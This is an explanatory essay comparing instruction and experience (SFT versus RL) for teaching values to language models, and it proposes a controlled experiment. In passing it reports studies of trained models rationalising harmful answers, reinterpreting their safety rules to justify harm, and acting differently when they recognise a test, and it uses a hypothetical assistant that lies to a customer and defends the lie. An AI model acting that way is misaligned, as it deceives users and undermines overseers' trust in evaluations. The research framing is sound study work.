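Transcripts of an honest salesman don't show what to do after lying to a customer, because he never lies. If an assistant trained on them lies about a laptop, it must then choose between admitting the lie and defending it, and none of its examples cover that choice. If it trains on its own conversations instead, it will sometimes lie and get feedback on what it does next.

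In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on how costly this problem can be. Suppose a task has T steps and each bad step costs 1. The learner makes a mistake with probability at most ε in the states the demonstrator visits. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is then at most ε. In the worst case every step from there on is bad, which costs T − t + 1. Adding this up over all the steps gives

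extra cost ≤ ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

The total error from imitation is at most εT², so it can grow with the square of the task's length, T.

A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a way to avoid this growth, called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. Suppose it ends up making mistakes with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, and one mistake adds at most u to the total cost. Then, apart from small terms for imperfect training,

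extra cost ≤ u · ε · T

which grows only in proportion to T, as long as u doesn't grow with T as well.

Suppose an assistant negotiates with a supplier's software and has a 1% chance of making a first misleading statement in any message. The table shows how many misleading messages to expect if the assistant keeps misleading the supplier after the first slip, and how many if it recovers in the next message.

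| Messages it sends | Never recovers | Recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 7.23 | 0.4 |

Doubling the length of the negotiation nearly quadruples the number of misleading messages in the middle column but only doubles it in the right-hand one. The example assumes that an imitator never recovers, which is the worst case. A language model has been trained on many accounts of people admitting that they lied, so it may recover without correction. The example also gives both assistants the same 1% error rate, although the corrected one has to learn how to act in more kinds of state. And it assumes that mistakes can be repaired. If one lie ruins the whole negotiation, u is as large as the number of messages left, and the advantage of correction disappears.

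In DAgger, the learner acts for itself but the expert then supplies the right action, as in a demonstration, so it isn't reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites the 2011 work for the point that learning from the learner's own states can work better than learning from the expert's, even when the same expert supplies the training data for both. The bounds therefore support training on the model's own behaviour, but they don't favour training on scores over training on target text.

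### Does RL generalise better?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of the two methods in language models. The researchers used a Llama model with 11 billion weights that can also read images. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The researchers also tested it on cards of a different colour and on routes in new cities. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation in the tests of new rules.

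| Test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new values for face cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, new kind of direction | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card game, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The second row gives the share of individual steps that were correct.)

In the card game, the prompt always stated how much the face cards were worth, so to do well in the test, the model had to follow a written rule that differed from the one it had practised. SFT made it worse at this and RL made it better, so here experience preserved the model's ability to follow an instruction.

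RL also gave the model more chances to learn from its mistakes. After a wrong answer, a checking program identified the error and the model tried again. With the same total computation, RL improved the score under the new rule by 6.0 points when the model had ten checks, but by only 0.5 points when it had one. RL needed SFT first. Without it, the original model gave long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score, and RL never improved them.

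Later studies attribute much of SFT's poor generalization to its training data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on one fixed prompt template kept following the training instructions even when given different ones. Varying the prompts and adding written reasoning to the answers made SFT match or beat RL on their benchmarks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the gap as a data problem, and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples used to train models that take images as input.

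RL and SFT also often learn from very different amounts of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on maths problems and tested it on twelve sets of tasks in other areas, such as science and planning. RL raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse, but RL had used eight attempts per problem. When the researchers gave SFT as many correct answers as the model had produced during RL, about 39,000, it nearly caught up. It caught up fully when they added about 98,000 wrong answers to match RL's total number of attempts. They suggest that wrong answers help because many contain correct intermediate steps.

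With that much data, SFT beat RL when 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model. This weakens the claim that SFT can only memorise, but most of the data in the best mixture existed only because another copy of the model had already learned by acting. Some of the differences between methods may also have little to do with reasoning. On a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, a model trained only on the larger model's answers scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because it often answered in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

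Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that researchers can also stop SFT too early. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on another model's long solutions to 20,480 maths problems. After one pass through the data, it was much better at maths but worse at following instructions, and little better at some tests of coding and science. After eight passes, its science score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% and its coding score from 37.5% to 55.1%, and it followed instructions slightly better than before training. Smaller models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions.

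The same training also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. Their reasoning sometimes justified doing so, for example by claiming that the answer would serve educational purposes. The drop in safety was much smaller when the researchers removed the long reasoning from the training examples. A skill can therefore generalise widely while conduct gets worse, so none of these comparisons of maths and card games can show whether RL or SFT is better for teaching values.

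### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues studied how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained a small Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and instruction following. RL and SFT could reach similar scores on the new task, but SFT weakened the model's earlier abilities much more.

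The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answers and the trained model's answers on the new task. RL changed these answers less. To find out why, the researchers trained models on the science questions in four ways, varying whose answers the model learned from and whether it also learned from wrong ones.

| | Model's own fresh answers | Answers from elsewhere |
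|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Small change, little forgetting | Large change, more forgetting |
| Right and wrong answers | Small change, little forgetting | Large change, more forgetting |

The difference came from whose answers the model trained on. Another group had attributed RL's advantage to its use of wrong answers, but this experiment contradicts that explanation. In the top left cell, the model imitates its own correct answers, so the training is SFT in form.

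The laptop example shows why training a model on its own answers keeps it close to where it started. Suppose its possible answers are "No, it's refurbished" with probability 0.16, "It's a repaired return" with probability 0.04, and "Yes, brand new" with probability 0.80. Keeping only the honest answers raises the first two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence from the original distribution is then log(1/0.2), or 1.61. A demonstrator who always says "It's a repaired return" is equally honest, but copying him perfectly gives a divergence of log(1/0.04), or 3.22. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers gives the smallest possible divergence for a model that always earns the reward. They also prove that, under certain conditions, RL converges to the closest such solution the model can represent.

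SFT on carefully chosen examples can also limit forgetting. In a toy task with images of digits, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to what the network already predicted. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. The advantage therefore comes from training on answers the model was already fairly likely to give, and RL is one way to get them.

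For values, this helps only if the starting model's values are good. RL that changes little would also preserve a habit of flattering customers, unless the reward happened to penalise it. Staying close to the starting model on the new task may not preserve everything the model learned earlier, since OpenAI found that further RL largely outweighed the effects of its midtraining documents.

### Moral rewards in games and dilemmas

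Researchers have also used RL to teach moral conduct directly. In 2024, Tennant and colleagues trained a small language model to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Typical payoffs are 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets nothing. In a single round, a player who counts only his own points always does better by defecting.

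The researchers replaced this selfish reward with moral ones. A utilitarian reward added up both players' points, which makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. A deontological reward penalised defecting against someone who had just cooperated. Some of the strategies the model learned carried over to other two-player, two-choice games. This was an early demonstration that RL can teach a language model a moral strategy that extends beyond its training game, though the new games closely resembled that one. An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that this similarity and the long training make it hard to prove that the model had generalised a principle.

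An and Du used written dilemmas instead. In one, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again, and the model must decide whether to kill him. In their data, the utilitarian answer is to kill him, and the duty-based and virtue ethics answers are both to refuse. They trained a Qwen model with four billion weights on 119 dilemmas where the three theories disagreed, then tested it on 50 others without mentioning any theory in the prompt.

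The reward was 3 points for the choice that fitted the target theory, −1 for the other choice and −3 if the decision was unclear. The model also got 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2. The table shows how well the model's test choices fitted the target theory.

| Target theory | Score before RL | Best score during RL |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
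| Duty-based | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

These scores are not shares of correct choices. For each theory, An and Du first calculated a raw score s, which measures how often the model's choices agreed with it, and then converted the three raw scores so that they add up to 1:

score for a theory = exp(s/τ) / [sum of exp(s/τ) over the three theories]

A small τ greatly exaggerates small differences between raw scores. If τ were 0.1, raw scores of 0.7 for virtue ethics and 0.6 for each of the others would become about 0.58 and 0.21, close to the figures before RL. The model's initial preference for virtue ethics may therefore have been slight.

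The gains are still large, but An and Du picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test dilemmas, which makes the results look better than they would on fresh ones. This matters for the duty-based model, which peaked halfway through training and then declined. The test dilemmas came from the same dataset as the training ones, so the model had to apply a theory to new stories in a familiar format, not to its own conduct as an agent. An and Du also didn't train a model to imitate the same choices, so the experiment can't show whether learning by RL made any difference.

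### How much of this is experience?

One reply to the case for experience is that people usually derive the reward from rules. In the card game, the checking program applied the rule stated in the prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers turned moral theories into formulas. An and Du got their labels from Claude Sonnet 4, which was given written instructions for reasoning according to each theory. The values in these experiments came from text, although the model received them as scores.

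This is a good reason not to credit experience with the content of a value. But no one can tell from a rule against misleading customers that this particular assistant tends to mislead them after promising fast delivery. The assistant has to act before anyone can find that out, and the feedback then applies the rule where the assistant breaks it. Grounded rewards depend less on written rules, but someone still has to choose the signal, and few signals track honesty well. Laptop returns, for example, reflect only the lies that customers discover.

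Another reply is that a model's attempts come from habits it learned from text. An and Du's algorithm, for instance, learns nothing from a prompt if all the sampled answers get the same score. It sampled four answers per prompt, so a response the model gives 1% of the time would appear for only about 4% of prompts. An and Du think the model's existing preference for virtue ethics may explain why further training in virtue ethics had no effect.

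This dependence is strongest in short training runs. RL can build on each small change, so over a longer run a habit that was rare at first can become common and then lead to others that were almost absent from the original model. AlphaProof, for example, generated about a thousand times as many proofs as it started with, and learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. Moving that far from human habits would be harder with values, because no proof checker can confirm that an unfamiliar moral choice is right.

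The most damaging objection to the claim that RL generalises better than SFT is that many studies change the learning algorithm and the source of the data together, and often the number of answers per problem as well. When Hou and colleagues matched the number of answers, the gap in generalisation closed. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the data source separately from the algorithm and found that the source explained the difference in forgetting. RL did generalise better in several experiments, but the claim doesn't hold as a general one about learning from reward.

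### Two questions that remain well posed

A researcher can still ask whether a model learns a value better from its own behaviour or from someone else's. A fair comparison needs two sets of answers that are equally honest, cover the same situations and come with the same kind of feedback. The four-way experiment on science questions comes close to this design and found a clear difference in forgetting. Training on bad conduct provides some further evidence, since deliberately wrong answers caused less conditional misalignment in GPT-4.1 when it had written them itself. But authorship may not be exactly what matters, because carefully chosen labels worked even better than the model's own answers in the toy task. An experimenter should therefore also measure how likely the model was to give each answer before training.

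A score and a target text may also differ in how much they teach about the same behaviour. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that a laptop is new and then defends the lie. One copy of the assistant could get −1 for that reply, while another learns to predict an honest reply at the same point in the conversation. Both copies would be learning from their own mistake, but only the second would see what to do instead. A coach's written advice usually worked better than a judge's score, but the tests measured only the general quality of answers.

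These two questions are independent, as DAgger shows by combining the learner's own states with an expert's target actions. Neither has a tested answer for honesty under pressure. An assistant that has learned from its own lies to customers might also deal more honestly with a supplier's software, but the experiments with games and written dilemmas can't show whether it would.

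## What a fair comparison would hold constant

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an assistant deals more honestly with a supplier after learning from its own lies to customers or after reading a rule against lying. The two versions of the assistant should differ only in how they learned, but they can also differ in how much text they learned from, since a rule can fit in one sentence and a record of the assistant's attempts can fill a million tokens. At least ten other things can easily differ, and each could produce a result that looks like an effect of instruction or experience.

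### The same model with the same information

The models should start from the same weights. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) note in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that earlier comparisons of fine-tuning with prompting used models of different sizes. When they used the same models and the same number of examples for both, fine-tuned models could generalise well to unfamiliar data after all.

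The starting model's stage of training matters as well as its size. Li and colleagues started from a base model in the cheese experiment. In the tests of agentic misalignment they started from instruction-tuned models, because they wanted to know whether their method would improve models like those in use. One reader of their work worried that a model already trained as an assistant might treat the documents as a description of how it should appear, and act to match. If so, the same documents could affect base and instruction-tuned models differently.

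The models also need equal information about the intended value. Otherwise, one may do better because its training data covered more. Lampinen and colleagues came close to equal information in their work on facts. They put the same documents either in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data, and in their most elaborate dataset they replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that pretraining couldn't supply the answers. With the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because models performed worse with longer prompts. Prompting still did better than fine-tuning on average despite this disadvantage, so unequal information doesn't explain the result.

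Psychologists met the same problem with people. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave some participants a written description of a gamble's odds and had others learn the odds by sampling outcomes. Participants who read the odds chose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, while those who sampled chose as if they gave them too little. Part of this description–experience gap came from unequal evidence, because most participants who sampled took small samples, which often miss a rare outcome. Someone who samples seven times, for example, has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing an outcome that has a probability of 10%.

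In 2008, Tim Rakow, Kali Demes and Ben Newell gave people descriptions of the samples that other participants had drawn, and most of the gap between choices from description and choices from experience disappeared. Other experiments with matched samples found that some of it remained. A comparison of language models could also go wrong if the instructions and the training episodes cover different cases. For example, a rule about disclosing repairs covers a laptop with a replaced hinge, but a short RL run might never include one.

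One solution is to derive one learner's text from another learner's experience. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, had one group of 40 people learn video games by playing them. Another 40 played the same games with advice, each piece written by one member of the first group. The researchers also recorded how much useful information each message contained and whether any of it was wrong, which helps distinguish bad advice from a failure to use good advice. Advice made people learn faster and take fewer risks. But no group had advice without playing, so the experiment shows what advice adds to experience and can't compare advice alone with experience alone.

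### Resources, wording and reasons

An experimenter can equalise tokens, weight updates or computation, but seldom all three. Suppose one model makes 4,000 attempts of 250 tokens each and another reads a record of them. Both train on a million tokens, but the first learns from 4,000 scores and the second from a million target tokens. By a common estimate, a model with N weights needs about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on one. The first model therefore uses about 8N operations per token, a third more than the second, before counting the grader.

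These choices can decide the result. In the comparisons of RL with SFT, the gap in generalisation closed once both methods used the same number of attempts. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute many of the conflicting results on fine-tuning and prompting to unequal resources. Some studies gave the two methods different numbers of examples, and others fine-tuned for only one pass through the data. Ghosh and colleagues gave both methods the same examples and compared each at its best settings. They did not equalise computation, because fine-tuning uses it in training and prompting uses it every time the model answers. An experimenter should hold constant the resource that the question is about and report the others.

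The format of the text can matter as much as its content. Lampinen and colleagues found that splitting documents into separate sentences often made fine-tuning much more effective, even after controlling for dataset size and the number of updates. On one benchmark, however, splitting made ordinary fine-tuning worse. If an experimenter writes the rule as encyclopaedia articles and the record of attempts as chat logs, a difference between the models could come from the formats. Writing both in the same mixture of formats would prevent this.

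A fair comparison should also control for reasons, because written rules often come with explanations and scores never do. A model trained on a rule with its reasons might do better than an RL-trained model only because of the reasons. Li and colleagues found a good way to isolate this effect, using three model specs with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons and values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many sub-rules. The specs with reasons and with sub-rules were the same length, and all three produced the same number of training tokens.

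Both additions lowered the rate of agentic misalignment. If Li and colleagues had compared only bare rules with explained rules, they might have credited the reasons with an improvement that extra detail could also produce. The reasons had a clearer effect on what they call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. The table shows how often this happened.

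| Spec used in training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The difference between the last two rows is the fair measure of what reasons add. It is 10 percentage points on Qwen2.5 but only 2 on Qwen3, where little misuse was left to prevent.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that, in the same research, documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value. Including both without that explanation wasn't enough. This suggests a stricter control, a text that contains the same values and rules but never connects them.

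The content of the reasons may matter too. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open OpenAI model on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from a rule about favouring America. After RL that rewarded breaking the rules, however, the three models were about equally harmful and argued their way around the rule against harm about equally often.

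This contradicts Li and colleagues less directly than it seems to. National advantage is an odd reason not to help someone make a weapon, and a reason that works in ordinary situations could still fail once training rewards the opposite conduct. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution before the RL began, so variation between training runs could have hidden a modest effect of reasons.

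### Equal learning and equal damage

Suppose one assistant discloses repairs in 95% of new chats about laptops and another in 70%. If the first is also more honest with suppliers, that may be only because it learned more from its training, so the comparison doesn't show which way of learning generalises better. An experimenter should therefore test both models on new cases of the kind they trained on before comparing them on anything else. Khursheed and colleagues did this before their RL, and found that their models nearly always preferred the cheeses and companies that the constitution favoured, which the original model rarely did. Lampinen and colleagues included reworded versions of the training facts among their questions to check that fine-tuning had taught the material at all.

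A fair comparison would also hold constant how far training moves each model from its starting point, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forgot more when training changed their answers more. If training on a rule changed an assistant a great deal, the assistant might fail a long negotiation with a supplier because it had become worse at long tasks. A researcher could mistake this for a value that didn't generalise. OpenAI checked for such damage by testing its three midtrained and untouched models on science and programming, and found no significant differences. Measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model on unrelated prompts would add a more sensitive check.

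Forcing all the models to move the same distance would be a mistake, because how far a method moves a model is one of its effects, and stopping one method early could leave its model only partly trained. It is better to save each model at several points during training and plot its score on unfamiliar cases against both its accuracy on familiar cases and its distance from the starting model. If one method scores higher at every level of accuracy and distance, neither of them can explain its advantage.

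### Tests that favour neither model

If only one model has the rule in its prompt, the test compares reading the rule with remembering it. Cook and colleagues found that models ran functions more reliably with the code in the prompt than after training on it, so a visible rule is a considerable advantage. The main test should therefore leave the rule out of every prompt. Repeating the test with the rule in every prompt would help explain failures. A model that makes the right choice only when it sees the rule can apply it, but either hasn't learned it from training or doesn't use it without seeing it.

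Different prompts also make some measurements misleading. Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting, using strings from invented formal languages, which have fixed grammatical rules. They argue that the probability a model assigns to a correct string isn't comparable across the two methods, because both the prompts and the weights differ. They instead measured how well a model's probabilities separated correct strings from similar incorrect ones. By this measure, fine-tuning was usually better on the language in the training data, but the two methods were equally good on other languages. An equivalent test for values would check whether a model ranks the honest answer above a plausible dishonest one.

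A test can also favour one model by resembling its training more than the other's. A multiple-choice question about disclosure resembles a document that explains the rule, while a chat with a customer resembles the assistant's own attempts. The effect of OpenAI's midtraining documents was clear on questions much like the documents and mostly disappeared on questions very different from them, so either kind of test alone would have been misleading. A fair comparison should include some tests close to each kind of training and some in a format that neither model has seen.

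The last factor to hold constant is awareness of being tested, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI didn't control for this, but one of its tests reduces the risk by starting from real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and having the model write the next reply. Researchers can also check whether a model's reasoning mentions being tested, and compare results from conversations where it does and doesn't. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and excluding the conversations that mention one may leave a different set for each model.

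### An experiment with five models

The following design shows how these controls could work together. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

The value should be one that pretraining hasn't taught. Khursheed and colleagues included the preferences about cheese and America because their starting model lacked them. That model already partly followed the rules about honesty and harm, which made the effect of training on those rules harder to see. Here, the value is a preference for things that have had exactly two previous owners, when the options are otherwise equally good. Nobody seems to hold this preference, but it can affect decisions about laptops, houses or violins. Because people often prefer fewer owners, half the questions offer an alternative with one owner and half an alternative with three or more. A model that always prefers fewer owners then scores 50%, the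 same as guessing.

Five copies of the same model go through a text stage and an RL stage.

| Model | Text stage | RL stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral text | Scored for choosing the item with two owners |
| B | Record of A's attempts and scores | Scored only for the format of its replies |
| C | Rule that an independent reader wrote from A's record | Scored only for the format of its replies |
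| D | The same rule as C | Scored for choosing the item with two owners |
| E | Neutral text | Scored only for the format of its replies |

Model A makes 4,000 attempts at helping customers choose between two items. B then trains on a record of these attempts, with the scores written out as text. The independent reader is a different language model that is given A's record but not the intended value. It writes a sentence or two stating what earns a high score, without giving a reason. Another program rewords this statement, without adding cases, until it fills a million tokens, the same length as B's record. The neutral text describes the same goods and their owners but favours none of them. All five models process the same number of tokens and make the same number of attempts. E shows the effect of this training without the value.

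B is what experimental psychologists call a yoked control. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around an apparatus, and its movements pulled the other in a small carriage. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that walked developed normal visual control of their movements. B likewise gets A's experiences without acting on them.

Each block is a full set of five models, and the experiment has 16 blocks with different random seeds, for a total of 80 trained models. In each block, B and C learn from that block's A, as each adviser in the video-game experiment was paired with one player. The text stage comes first in half the blocks and last in the other half. If it always came first, what B and C had learned would have to survive a later stage of training, while what A had learned by acting would not.

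Every model answers 400 questions in each of four tests:

- The familiar test has new pairs of the goods used in training, in the same kind of customer chat.
- The new-goods test keeps the chat but changes the goods to houses, boats and violins.
- In the flood test, the model runs a warehouse and must decide what to rescue first. The ownership records are in a file that it has to open, and nobody mentions them.
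- In the cost test, the item with two owners costs slightly more, so that the value conflicts with the customer's savings.

The models answer all 1,600 questions once without the rule in the prompt and once with it, which makes 256,000 answers in total.

Adding test questions does little to make up for having too few training runs. Suppose the true accuracy of runs that differ only in their random seed has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. At an accuracy of 70%, testing on 400 questions adds a sampling error of 2.3 points, so each score has a standard deviation of √(5² + 2.3²), or 5.5 points. Unlimited questions would reduce that standard deviation only to 5 points. The table shows the resulting 95% margins of error, assuming the models' scores vary independently.

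| Blocks | Difference between two models | Interaction between the rule and acting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±12 points | ±18 points |
| 8 | ±7 points | ±9 points |
| 16 | ±4 points | ±6 points |

The interaction estimate is less precise because it combines the scores of A, C, D and E. With a single block, an experimenter couldn't estimate the margin of error at all. Comparisons between constitutions that each went through character training once have this problem.

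### What the results would mean

Suppose A, B and C do equally well on the familiar test. Their results on the flood test could then follow several patterns.

| Result on the flood test | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A is well above B | Acting and being scored teaches more than a record of the same attempts |
| A and B are equal, and both are above C | Details of particular cases help, and the rule left them out |
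| C is above both A and B | A general statement carries further than the cases behind it |
| A, B and C are equal, and all are above E | How the model learned matters little once it has learned equally much |
| A, B, C and E are all near 50% | The preference stayed within the training situations |

The first result would still have two possible explanations, because A both produced the replies and received scores that changed the size and direction of its updates, while B did neither. A sixth model could separate the explanations by training on A's recorded replies, with A's scores as multipliers as in RL, without producing any replies itself. If it matched A, the scores would account for the difference, and if it matched B, A's advantage would have come from producing the replies.

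If C did badly, the independent reader might have written a poor rule, such as that customers should get "items with some history". The experimenter could check this by putting each rule in a fresh model's prompt and counting how many familiar questions it gets right. A poor rule would show that the conversion from experience to instruction had lost something, but not that models learn badly from rules.

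Including D makes it possible to measure the interaction between the rule and acting. If C and E did equally well but D did much better than A, the rule would have helped only a model that also acted, and D's success couldn't be divided between the rule and acting. The interaction must be calculated in both percentages and log-odds, using scores from the end of training because E would never match the others' accuracy on familiar questions.

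Because the rule is arbitrary, a result from this experiment might not hold for honesty. A preference for two previous owners has no moral point and no natural reasons behind it, and a model could apply it without judging anyone's interests. Repeating the experiment with honesty would bring back the problem that the starting model already knows a great deal about the value. The best evidence would therefore come from running both experiments and checking whether their results agree.

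### How much a rule conveys depends on the reader

The design is meant to match the information in B's record and C's rule by deriving both from the same attempts. An ideal reader could work out the value from either, but a language model may extract much more from one than from the other. How much information a text gives depends on which model reads it.

Yilun Xu and colleagues made this precise in 2020, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They define the usable information in a text by how much it improves the predictions of a particular class of readers:

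usable information = (average loss without the text) − (average loss with the text)

Both losses are the lowest that any reader in the class can achieve. A reader who has the key can get all the information in an encrypted rule, while a reader who can't break the code gets none. Decrypting the rule adds usable information, but no information in the ordinary mathematical sense. Lampinen and colleagues point to this theory to explain why writing out the consequences of their training sentences improved fine-tuning even though it added no new facts.

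The same applies to the rule about previous owners. Suppose two models both choose the right item with probability 0.5 before training on the rule. After training, a model that is bad at applying stored rules chooses the right item with probability 0.52, and one that is good at it does so with probability 0.9. The same text has produced a gain of log₂(0.52/0.5), or 0.06 bits, in the first model and log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, in the second. Cook and colleagues' finding that one function's code can be worth 100 worked examples is also specific to the models they tested, which had already been trained to turn code into behaviour.

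The model that Colas and colleagues built to explain how people learn video games has the same dependence in its formula:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

T is a theory of the game's rules, E is the player's experience and L is the advice. The advice "avoid yellow" supports the theory that yellow objects are deadly only if the learner expects people who believe that theory to give such advice. P(L | T) represents this expectation, which another language model supplied in the experiments. A learner with no idea how people give advice would assign the same P(L | T) to every theory and would learn nothing from the advice.

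Since the information in the texts can't be matched directly, accuracy on familiar questions can stand in for it. The experimenter saves A, B and C at many points in training and compares them on the distant tests at points where each gets, for example, 85% of new familiar questions right. If a model's errors fall equally on both options, an accuracy of a gives

information per choice = 1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a)

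At 85% this is 0.39 bits, compared with 0 at 50% and 1 at 100%. Models matched this way have learned the same amount about which familiar choices the value favours, however they learned it. The experimenter should choose the checkpoints using one set of familiar questions and check the match on another, because a model can do well on one set partly by luck.

Two models can both score 85% on this measure without having learned the same thing. One might follow the rule for every kind of item with occasional mistakes, while the other follows it perfectly for laptops and guesses about watches. Comparing their answers question by question would reveal some of these differences. The experimenter should also report how much training each model needed to reach 85%, because a developer has to pay for it. C might need ten passes through its text, for example, while A needs half its attempts.

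Matching by accuracy makes every result depend on the starting model. If that model is bad at applying stored rules, C might need so much training to reach 85% that it forgets other skills and fails the flood test. If the model is better prepared, C might reach 85% quickly and do better than A. Both results would be correct, and neither a larger sample nor a cleaner baseline would remove the conflict, because E already has whatever values and skills pretraining gave it.

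An experimenter could therefore conclude, at most, that a rule generalised better than scored attempts for a particular model and value, at equal accuracy on familiar cases. This would not answer the usual question of whether instruction generalises better than experience, but it would still be useful to a developer about to train that model or a similar one.

Researchers could also study how the result depends on the starting model. They could first use invented functions like Blaankle to measure how well several models apply rules seen only in training, then run the five-model experiment on each. If C's advantage over A grew steadily with this ability, a developer could measure the ability in a new model and predict whether a written rule or practice with scores would generalize further.
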